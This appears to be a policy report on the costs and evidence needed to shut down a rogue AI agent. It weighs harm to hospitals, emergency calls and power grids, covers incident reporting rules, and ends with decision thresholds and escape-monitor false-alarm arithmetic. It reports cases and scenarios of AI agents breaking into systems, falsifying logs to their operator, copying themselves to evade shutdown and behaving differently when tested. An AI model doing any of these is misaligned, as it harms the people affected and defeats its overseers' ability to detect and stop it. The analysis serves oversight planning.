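A government that can't cut off the internet completely may cut the electricity instead, which is more expensive. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that on September 30 an Iranian deputy communications minister said the state would have to do this in a crisis if Starlink satellite terminals spread widely, because it could no longer cut off the internet. The loss would then depend little on how much output relies on the internet, since almost all output relies on electricity.

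## What would a shutdown do to hospitals, emergency calls and power grids?

A late blood test or an emergency call that never connects can kill someone, but it barely changes estimates of lost output. Nobody has measured how shutting down an AI system affects patients, because no government has ordered a shutdown large enough to affect them. The closest evidence comes from criminal attacks on hospitals, botched software updates and broken power lines.

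### What stops in a hospital

Suppose an order closes the data centers that hold a hospital's records while an ambulance is bringing in a man with a suspected stroke. The crew's notes don't reach the emergency department. The doctors can't look up whether he takes blood thinners, which would make a clot-dissolving drug dangerous. The scanner still works, but it may be unable to send the images to a specialist in another building. The laboratory can test his blood, although someone has to carry the results upstairs on paper.

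Hospitals have "downtime procedures" for computer outages, mostly paper forms and phone calls. How much a hospital would need these depends on what the shutdown order covers. Withdrawing one AI model would stop only the tools built on it, such as software that drafts doctors' notes. Disconnecting the network would leave the hospital's own computers running but cut them off from everything outside.

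The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 gives some idea of how many services can fail together. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with usable data (34 percent) lost at least one service. The data came from a system designed to detect ransomware, which probed hospitals' internet addresses every few hours and recorded which ones stopped responding.

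The researchers then tried to identify what each of the 1,098 failed services did. They judged that 239 directly affected patients, including portals for viewing records, archives of scans, fetal monitors and systems that send documents when a patient changes hospitals. More than half were irrelevant to patients or impossible to identify. About 58 percent of the disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8 percent lasted more than two days.

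Tully and colleagues could tell from outside that a service had stopped, but not whether staff had a workaround or whether any patient was harmed. A Microsoft cloud failure overlapped with the bad update and may have caused some of the outages. Which of the two caused an outage hardly matters here, since a shutdown order could take down the same services.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The best evidence on whether patients die when a hospital loses its computers comes from ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's files until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with claims to Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Hospitals treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths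 before discharge rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier draft of the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Because hospitals can't predict when criminals will strike, the researchers treated the timing as random. They compared patients who were in the hospital on the day of the attack with patients who had gone home in the previous five weeks. The first group would be sicker even without an attack, so they subtracted the difference between the same two groups at hospitals that were not under attack.

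The result depends on which hospitals they used for comparison. Deaths rose by 0.77 percentage points (about 21 percent) relative to other hospitals in the same state, narrowly missing the usual standard of statistical significance. They rose by 1.2 points (36 percent) relative to hospitals attacked later. Neprash and colleagues use the second kind of comparison in the appendix to the published article, which probably explains its higher figure. The draft's two estimates amount to roughly one extra death for every 80 to 130 Medicare patients who were in the hospital when the attack began.

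The draft found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, which is a reason for caution. The attacks may have hastened deaths that would have come within weeks anyway, or the estimate may have been too imprecise to show an effect. The increase that the draft did find was generally larger in the 31 most severe attacks, in which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, and this supports a real effect. It was larger still for Black patients, at 62 to 73 percent.

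Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths there. A month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021 put more strain on neighboring hospitals. Two adjacent emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more strokes to treat, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) reports that emergency visits to nearby hospitals rose by 15 percent.

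### The Synnovis attack in London

On June 3, 2024, criminals launched a cyber-attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in southeast London. Although the hospitals' own computers were not the target, the two hospital groups that relied on Synnovis most had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*.

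The attack also left these hospitals unable to match donated blood to patients, so they gave patients type O blood, which is safe for nearly everyone. This contributed to a national shortage of type O. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) records that Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December.

Managers later confirmed nearly 600 incidents, and patients' care suffered in 170 of them. They classed 155 of those as low harm, 14 as moderate and one as severe, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025). King's College Hospital, one of the hospital groups, investigated an unexpected death during the attack and found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to it. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first case in which health officials publicly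 confirmed that a cyberattack had helped cause a death.

An order to close a data center could do similar harm if a laboratory's software ran there. The officials giving the order might not know about the software, because the hospitals that depend on the laboratory would not be on the data center's list of tenants.

### How an ordered shutdown would differ

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts average hospital downtime after a successful ransomware attack at more than 24 days. Ransomware attackers want to cause disruption, and they leave behind files that nobody can open or trust. A shutdown order need not damage any data. Officials could warn hospitals beforehand and reverse the order within hours if they turned out to be wrong.

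An order could be worse than an attack in one respect, though, because an attack usually leaves nearby hospitals working. If officials disconnected a whole region, ambulances would have no better hospital to go to, and their crews might be unable to phone ahead. The mortality figures could therefore be too low for a regional disconnection that lasted days, although they are probably much too high for a two-hour closure of one data center.

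Leaving an agent running could also harm patients. The hypothetical agent on leased servers has already broken into hospital systems, so officials would be comparing the danger it poses to patients with the danger a shutdown poses to the same patients.

### Emergency calls

In September 2025 a precaution at the Australian phone company Optus accidentally blocked emergency calls. Before a firewall upgrade, an engineer decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution", a step not taken in any of the six earlier upgrades in the same program. Nobody diverted the traffic, according to TelSoc's account of an independent review by the executive Kerry Schott.

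Ordinary calls were quickly rerouted, but calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, often were not, because each one required a new registration with the network. AAP reported that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed over about 14 hours.

A phone that can't reach its own network is supposed to use any other network in range. Only 66 calls got through that way, and another 84 got through by a different route within Optus. Optus had set phones to drop a connection attempt after ten seconds, while other Australian companies allow at least 150, and the review suspected that the short limit had made switching less reliable. Switching often took 40 to 60 seconds even when it worked. Information Age quotes Schott as saying that people in an emergency are unlikely to wait that long in silence.

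Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, and a government official put the number at three (Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). Optus later said the police had told it that only two were linked. Even for those two, a link does not prove that an ambulance would have arrived in time.

Optus took about 13 hours to understand what was wrong, partly because nearly everything else worked. It monitored emergency calls as a national total, which hid the failures in a few states. Five customers rang to say they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but the call center did not pass on their complaints. The company tested emergency calls only after an ambulance service contacted it. In July 2026 the Australian regulator took Optus to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its emergency-call duties (ACMA, 2026).

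Telstra, a rival company, also had an outage that same month. It affected more than 600 emergency calls, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*. It also disrupted trains and payment terminals at as many as 80,000 businesses, according to a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party.

A network disconnection order would require engineers to do roughly what the Optus engineer did, probably in more of a hurry. If it covered several phone companies, phones might have no other network to switch to. As a simple precaution, technicians could make test emergency calls in the affected area as soon as the order took effect, and the order could be reversed there if those calls failed.

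### Why losing a large customer strains the grid

Power grids store little electricity, so power plants must produce almost exactly as much as customers use at each moment. In a conventional plant, steam, gas or water turns a generator's rotor, and customers' demand acts as a brake on it. The generators on a grid turn in step, at a speed that makes the current alternate 60 times a second (60 hertz) in the United States.

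If a very large customer suddenly disconnects, the turbines push as hard as before against a weaker brake. The rotors speed up and the frequency rises. Engineers estimate how fast it rises at first with this formula:

> Rise per second = normal frequency × power lost ÷ (2 × inertia constant × capacity of the running generators)

The inertia constant, typically a few seconds, is how long a generator could supply its full output from the energy stored in its spinning parts. Suppose it is four seconds and generators with a total capacity of 500 gigawatts are running. Losing a customer that uses 1.5 gigawatts would then raise the frequency by about 0.02 hertz in the first second, which is harmless. On an island with only 5 gigawatts running, the same loss would raise it by more than 2 hertz per second, which could easily cause a blackout.

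The effect of a sudden drop in demand therefore depends as much on the size of the grid as on the size of the customer. Ireland's grid operators have recorded four such drops at data centers since 2022, the largest 387 megawatts, according to Utility Dive. A drop of that size would have little effect on the grid that covers the eastern United States, but it was enough for the Irish operators to propose new rules.

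Normally, automatic controls at the power plants detect the higher speed and let in less steam or water, and operators lower output further if needed. If the frequency rises too far before these steps take effect, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which can turn the surplus into a shortage.

Voltage rises for a different reason. Voltage drops along a line as current flows through it, and operators compensate with equipment such as capacitor banks, which raise the voltage. When the customer disconnects, less current flows and the voltage drops less, but the capacitors keep raising it. The voltage near the disconnected customer is then too high until somebody switches the capacitors off. High voltage can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect.

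### Two sudden losses in Northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else. Automatic switches kept trying to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, the longest of which lasted 66 milliseconds. The *Incident Review* by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains what happened next.

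Many data centers have controls that count such voltage dips. After three within a minute, they typically move the building to backup power until somebody switches it back by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss of demand was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centers. The frequency reached 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while voltage peaked at 7 percent above its nominal level. Neither was dangerous, although operators had to disconnect capacitor banks to bring the voltage down.

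A much bigger loss followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another line in the area out of service. Data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The voltage then rose so sharply that others, using 1,099 megawatts, switched too. PJM, the grid operator, puts the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 percent of the demand on its system and the most it has ever lost this way. Some accounts, including Henry's *Large Load Risk*, give about 3,000 megawatts, but that is close to the first wave alone. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. They reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability.

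These events suggest that the grid could probably handle the shutdown of one data center. Even a large one uses only a few hundred megawatts, and this grid absorbed the loss of roughly ten times that demand without warning. Disconnecting every data center in Northern Virginia at once would be far riskier. The second wave in 2026 suggests that the disconnection could also spread to data centers not covered by the order. Power Magazine points out that data centers copy one another's designs, so the same disturbance tends to trip many of them together.

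New rules may make such waves less likely. In July 2026 federal regulators ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for these customers. The first standards are due by the end of December, but PJM does not expect requirements to stay connected through brief disturbances until 2027.

### Backup power

In both Virginia events, the data centers had disconnected from the grid, but their computers could keep running. When grid power falters, batteries take over immediately and last long enough for a generator to start. Some sites use a heavy flywheel to supply power until a diesel engine takes over. The cooling equipment also needs backup power, because servers soon overheat without cooling.

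Cutting off a data center's electricity would start the same sequence. The shutdown would appear to the utility to have worked, because the building's demand would fall to zero, but the agent inside would keep running until the fuel ran out, and trucks might deliver more. This is the practical reason Colgan and colleagues have such a low opinion of grid disconnection as a way to stop an AI system.

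It would be better to have the operator's staff shut down the servers first. The building's power demand would then fall anyway, and the utility could cut the supply afterward to stop anyone from restarting the servers.

Turning everything back on also requires care, because power plants could not keep up if thousands of megawatts of demand returned at once. NERC therefore wants grid operators' agreements with large customers to limit how fast those customers may reconnect.

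### Running a grid without communications

A grid's control center receives measurements from substations, sends power plants new output targets every few seconds, and opens and closes switches remotely. Utilities carry much of this traffic on their own fiber and radio links, which a shutdown of the public internet might not affect. But some utilities lease lines from phone companies, and many small wind and solar farms use public networks.

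Losing these links would not immediately cut power, because the equipment that protects lines and steadies generators works locally. When hackers disabled part of the Viasat satellite network in February 2022, operators could no longer remotely monitor about 5,800 German wind turbines, but the turbines kept generating electricity.

A shutdown becomes dangerous when something else breaks and nobody can see it. In August 2003, an alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't realize that their lines were going out of service. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. If an official disconnected a region, its grid might keep running for a day or two and then fail because of an ordinary fault.

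Workers can do some of the job of running a power grid by hand. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and restored it within hours. But the utilities needed enough workers to send and a way to tell them where to go.

### The Iberian blackout

Cutting off electricity also takes down much of the communications network. On April 28, 2025, shortly after 12:30 p.m. Madrid time, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. European investigators found that voltage had risen out of control and made one power plant after another disconnect. The cause was different from that of the Virginia events, but the blackout shows that high voltage can shut down a grid when operators fail to contain it.

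Hospitals switched to generators and postponed routine operations. Mobile phone masts ran on batteries at first, then failed over wide areas during the afternoon, so people had trouble calling for help when they needed it more. Portugal's emergency services also had problems with their radio network. Most customers had electricity again by the next morning.

The people most exposed were often at home, where few have backup power. In Galicia, northwestern Spain, three members of one family died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a generator they were using to run a ventilator. Cases like this aren't enough to estimate how many people the blackout killed. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout, many of them from disease rather than accidents.

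A short power cut is much safer than a long one because backup supplies run down. After an hour without electricity, most phone masts would still work and most hospitals would cope. After several hours, they might not, and officials who had cut the power to stop an AI agent might have trouble reaching the people needed to restore it.

### Reducing power in stages

The case for shutting down in stages rests mainly on physics, but some practical evidence also supports it. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut the electricity use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by a quarter for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent work. The cluster was small and its operator cooperated, so the trial shows only that AI servers can reduce their demand gradually.

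An agent could use the extra time to copy itself elsewhere. Officials could reduce that risk by disconnecting the building from the network before lowering its power. Electricity demand might still fall quickly, since servers that answer users' questions are mostly idle when no questions arrive. When Facebook accidentally disconnected its own data centers in October 2021, their electricity use dropped by tens of megawatts. Its engineers brought services back gradually because a sudden surge could have damaged the electrical systems. Officials should therefore warn the grid operator even if they leave the power on.

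### Exempting hospitals and emergency calls

Utilities that have to cut off some of their customers in a shortage normally spare the circuits that supply hospitals. These exemptions depend on a list of facilities to spare, and many gas facilities had never asked to be on it before the Texas freeze of February 2021. Utilities cut off their power during the freeze, which reduced the gas supply to power plants and made the shortage worse. So many circuits were exempt that some utilities also could not rotate the outages among their other customers, who went without power in the cold for days.

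A list of exemptions for an AI emergency would have to be longer. Exempting a hospital's circuit does little good if the order closes the data center that holds its records or the laboratory that tests its patients' blood. Exempting particular online services is even harder. In early 2020, Indian officials allowed people in Kashmir to reach only approved websites, and many of those did not work properly because they loaded parts of their pages from unapproved addresses.

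The Optus outage is direct evidence that a written exemption for emergency calls is not enough to keep them working. Australian law already required those calls to get through, and phones had a way to switch networks, but three-quarters of the calls still failed.

### Fallback procedures and drills

The London hospitals used type O blood to keep transfusions going, and other laboratories took over some of the testing, but the hospitals still had to postpone thousands of appointments. If every laboratory in the region had lost its systems, the hospitals would have had no nearby laboratory to turn to.

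Hospitals cannot always rely on paper procedures when their computers fail. Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 reports of safety problems during failures of electronic health records, and in nearly half of them the hospital either had no procedure for the failure or did not follow the one it had. Tully and colleagues note that there is little general evidence on how patients fare while hospitals use such procedures. This makes it hard to say how many of the extra deaths during ransomware attacks better preparation would have prevented.

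There is even less evidence that drills help, and much of it comes from the organizations that run them. Facebook said that deliberately taking systems offline for practice helped it recover from its 2021 outage, though it had never rehearsed losing its whole internal network. Optus had a crisis manual of more than 40 pages, which Schott said nobody would read in a crisis.

A drill can reveal dependencies that nobody has listed. A hospital could disconnect one ward from its outside services for an hour on a quiet morning, with staff ready to reconnect it, and write down everything that stopped working. Officials planning a shutdown would need that information, and they couldn't collect it after an agent had escaped.

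## What could officials know in the first hours?

Before ordering a shutdown, an official would need to establish where the system is running, that something harmful is happening, that the system is causing it, that its operator can't stop it, and that the proposed measure would reach it. Companies hold most of the evidence on all five points. An official who got any of them wrong might switch off a harmless AI system, or close a building where the agent was running while it continued to run elsewhere.

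| What officials must establish | Useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Something harmful is happening | Reports of failures, security alerts, emergency calls | Hospitals, utilities, banks, phone companies, security companies |
| An AI system is causing it | Logs of the agent's instructions and actions; records of the intrusion | Developer, the firm running the agent, victims |
| The operator cannot stop it | Failed attempts to revoke credentials or stop the model | Developer, the firm running the agent, cloud provider |
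| Where it is running | Billing and lease records, server assignments, traffic records | Cloud provider, colocation operator, transit providers |
| The measure would reach it | Lists of copies, tenants, network connections and backup generators | Developer, building operator, network companies |

Intelligence agencies might help with any of these, especially if a foreign government were involved, but they would probably know much less about an American firm's servers in Virginia.

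### From a failing hospital to a particular server

Hospital staff know at once when their computers fail, but it takes longer for anyone to notice that computers at hospitals in several cities are failing for the same reason. Automated probes of hospitals' internet addresses, like those researchers used to count services lost in the CrowdStrike outage, could show officials the pattern within hours. The probes would not detect an AI agent that was quietly copying files.

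A victim's server records typically list the network address, time and commands of an intrusion. Officials can't easily tell from these whether the intruder was an AI agent or a skilled person with automated tools. The AI developer's logs are much better evidence, because they can include the agent's task, its written reasoning and each action it took. A developer could search its logs for a match if it had the exact time and network address of the attack.

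Officials would have to know which developer to ask, or ask all of them. After the Hugging Face breach, identifying the developer would have been a problem until OpenAI came forward. If the agent used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no logs. Somani and colleagues warn that people can run and modify such models with little oversight.

It is hard to prove that an operator can't stop an agent until somebody has tried to stop it. If the developer revokes the agent's credentials at noon and three hospitals still see the same attack at ten past, officials have far better evidence than a worried phone call from the developer. The company's own engineers may also realize that they have lost control before their managers admit it. This is one reason to give employees protected ways to tell the government, as Somani and colleagues advise.

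To find the machines, investigators would start with the network address that the victims saw. A cloud provider can match an address to a customer's account and the account to particular servers. But the address may belong to a machine that only relays traffic, and investigators would then have to repeat the process with another company.

American law lets communications and cloud providers voluntarily hand over customer records if they believe in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury. An attack on hospitals would easily qualify, but the government would need a subpoena or a court order to get records about the theft of consulting fees.

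Somani and colleagues also want governments to track computing resources. That would give officials a list of places to look, though the list could easily miss small sites.

Nobody can fully prove that a measure would reach the agent, because that would require proving that no other copy is running. But officials could test the measure by disconnecting one tenant's servers for ten minutes while several victims watched their own systems. If the attacks stopped and then resumed when the connection came back, officials would have good evidence that the agent was running on those servers and that disconnecting them interrupted it. The test would not reveal copies that were inactive at the time.

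### Records the agent could have changed

An agent with access to its operator's computers may be able to alter their records, as the hypothetical agent on leased servers did when it sent the firm false logs. Officials should therefore look for confirmation from sources the agent could not reach, such as a transit provider's traffic counts, a victim's backups or a technician on site. They should also check where each report came from, because two agencies that both rely on the developer's monitoring amount to a single source.

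### RAND's simulated White House meeting

The attacker's identity can matter as much as its location. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

In the story, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own and were now spreading worldwide and taking control of factories.

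The four sessions had 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held senior posts, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last session consisted entirely of officials. The third had 11 analysts and one official.

Participants in every session argued about who had attacked, because their preferred response depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that ideally included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. These responses conflicted, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help.

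Who or what caused the incident also affects which laws an American president could use, since some require a foreign threat or a war. A president who wrongly blamed China could order a shutdown under a power that didn't apply.

The participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, but isolating a data center could do serious harm, for example by cutting a hospital off from its records. The idea is still useful because officials could disconnect a suspect data center before they knew who had put the agent there, though they would need to know which data center to disconnect.

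Because the participants did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward aggressive preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, and asked which systems it could switch off individually. When they wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, they had only the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers whole industries. They also asked what side effects their measures would have, but nobody had good estimates.

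The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask than of what they would decide. RAND drew its findings from notetakers' records of the discussions, and it adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions. It also gave participants the right answer after a week, whereas real investigators might need longer or never be sure.

### The Medicare breach

The best-documented delay of 2026 followed an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

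OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

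OpenAI discovered the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of old training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach. Its security team had documented the intrusion by August 12. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email on a Friday afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing OpenAI's claim on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. They first asked OpenAI for details a week after that, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its original email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian.

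| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and national cyber officials knew | 9 days |

The nine days don't show how fast the Australian government could move in an emergency, because nobody was in danger and there was probably nothing left to shut down. If officials heard that hospitals were failing, they would presumably act even on a weekend.

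The 54 days are more worrying, because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach in that time. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. In October, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialized chips and spending more than $500,000 a day. By then it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. A search for one known victim at one known time should be far quicker, but it can't start until someone notices that the victim was affected.

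Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned that it was better to give a warning with partial information. That is surely right when officials might have to act within hours, although they will then have more false alarms to sort through.

A warning can also reach officials much faster. In June, Amazon called administration officials directly about Claude Fable 5, and the model was offline about a day later.

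### Reporting deadlines

Several governments now require companies to report serious incidents. Their deadlines range from an hour to more than two weeks.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (due to apply from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
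| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed the code, for their most capable models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules of November 2025 | Organizations that run networks | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies, if the incident is serious enough |

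Only the Chinese reporting deadlines, and perhaps California's 24-hour deadline, are short enough to help officials who must decide the same day. The Chinese rules cover cybersecurity incidents in general, and the reports come mainly from the organization whose network is affected. The government may therefore learn quickly that a hospital is under attack, but not that an AI agent is responsible.

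None of these deadlines would have helped much with the Medicare breach, because each one starts when the company discovers the incident. Counting from August 12, a 15-day limit would have required a report by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI's email. Even a four-hour limit would have required one only on August 12, almost eight weeks after the breach ended.

California's law probably would not have required a report about an agent that broke into a government website and hurt nobody. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

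Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on November 10 that AI companies would face mandatory breach reporting, independent checks of frontier models and a new safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The official review behind the announcement advised the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

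The new law could also cover how the government receives reports, because a strict deadline achieves little if the report goes to an inbox that nobody reads at night.

### Severity scales

Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks don't agree on how to escalate a risk. Officials have the same difficulty. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three other exercises that RAND held, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. One of the main subjects of discussion was when such attacks stop being a routine problem and become a national crisis.

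A shared severity scale could help. American agencies have rated cyber incidents from 0 to 5 since 2016, and the main federal agencies normally form a coordination group for any incident rated 3 or higher. A 5 means an imminent threat to critical infrastructure on a wide scale, to the stability of the government or to American lives. Officials could use this scale if an AI agent were disrupting hospitals.

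The scale measures danger to victims, though, and barely covers control. An agent that had escaped without hurting anyone might get a low rating, even if nobody knew where it was. A scale for AI incidents would need a separate rating for control, perhaps ranging from "the operator can stop it" to "the operator has tried and failed" to "nobody knows where it is running".

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which the system deliberately works against people. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and a planned series of escalating measures against an adversary. In the first hours, officials may be unable to tell which they are facing. His framework deliberately does not cover detection and verification, but he suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones. That is plausible once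 a city has lost power, but less plausible while an AI agent is still preparing to act.

Early severity ratings are often wrong. Japanese regulators first rated the March 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident 4 on the seven-level international scale, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 after a month. Most of the damage happened in the first days, but the regulators needed the rest of the month to work out how much radiation had escaped. A rating made three hours into an AI incident would deserve even less trust, and would be more useful for deciding whom to alert than for deciding which systems to shut down.

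### Government testing bodies

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test frontier models, so they may already know what a suspect model can do. If investigators found that an attack had used an unusual technique, the testers might be able to say that only two or three models could manage it. They could also run the suspect model in isolation to see whether it behaved the same way. Participants in RAND's American exercises wanted this kind of rapid analysis. Some thought the government would have to get it through a partnership with AI companies, where most of the experts work.

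Test results are only a rough guide to a real incident. Somani and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently in tests than it does in use. The version tested may also differ from the one involved in the incident. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so tests of a public model might have misled officials about it. Testers would need to arrange access to the models that companies use internally before an emergency.

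Officials would also need someone to notify them. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived.

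## How strong should the evidence be before a shutdown is ordered?

Officials would have to act on a probability in the first hours of an AI emergency, because proof would come too late. How high that probability should be depends on what the shutdown would cost, how much harm it could prevent and how likely it is to work. Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for AI emergencies, but decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, is a simple starting point.

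### Weighing the cost of an order against the danger

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm it would do if nobody stopped it, e the chance that the shutdown would stop it, and C the loss the shutdown would cause everyone else.

If officials do nothing, the expected harm (the average over many similar cases) is p × H. If they order the shutdown, society pays C whether or not the danger is real. It also suffers the harm if the danger is real and the shutdown fails, which adds p × (1 − e) × H. The order is worthwhile if its total is lower:

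> C + p × (1 − e) × H < p × H

This simplifies to p × e × H > C, which gives the threshold:

> p > C ÷ (e × H)

The three cases below use invented figures and assume that a shutdown has an even chance of working (e = 0.5), since the agent may have copies elsewhere. The $250 billion is roughly what the United States would lose if a quarter of its work stopped for 12 days.

| Measure | Cost | Harm if nobody acts | Threshold |
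|---|---|---|---|
| Regional shutdown | $2 billion | $100 billion | 4% |
| National disconnection | $250 billion | $100 billion | 500%, so never |
| National disconnection | $250 billion | $10 trillion | 5% |

In the second case, even if officials were certain of the danger, the measure would cost $250 billion and prevent an average of $50 billion in harm. In the third case, the same measure needs only slightly more evidence than the regional shutdown, because the danger is 100 times greater.

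The chance that a shutdown will work matters as much as the size of the danger. If the regional shutdown had only a 10 percent chance of stopping the agent, the threshold for ordering it would rise from 4 percent to 20 percent.

Doctors use the same kind of rule. In the threshold model described in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating are equally good. For example, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain that a patient has lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

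A law that set the same percentage threshold for every shutdown would be a mistake. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on AI systems with deliberate gaps in their abilities, makes the same point about detectors that decide when a system should stop and ask for help. It calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a detector should trigger more easily as the stakes rise.

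### Why one alarm is weak evidence

Suppose an automated monitor checks AI agents for signs of escape. It detects 95 percent of real escapes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases. If only one case in 1,000 is a real escape, most of the monitor's alarms will still be false.

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real escapes. It catches 95 of the escapes, but it also raises an alarm in 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, so when an official receives one, the probability of a real escape is about 9 percent.

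A second monitor with the same accuracy makes the evidence much stronger if its errors are independent of the first one's. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 real escapes but only about 10 of the 999 false alarms. When both monitors raise an alarm, the probability of a real escape is therefore about 90 percent.

Independence is hard to achieve, though. Two monitors might read the same falsified logs, or both mistake an authorized security test for an attack. If half of the first monitor's false alarms had a cause that also triggered the second, about 505 of the 999 would get a second alarm, and the probability of a real danger after both alarms would be only 15 percent. Even if just one in ten had such a cause, it would be about 45 percent. An official who assumed that the monitors were independent would greatly overestimate the probability.

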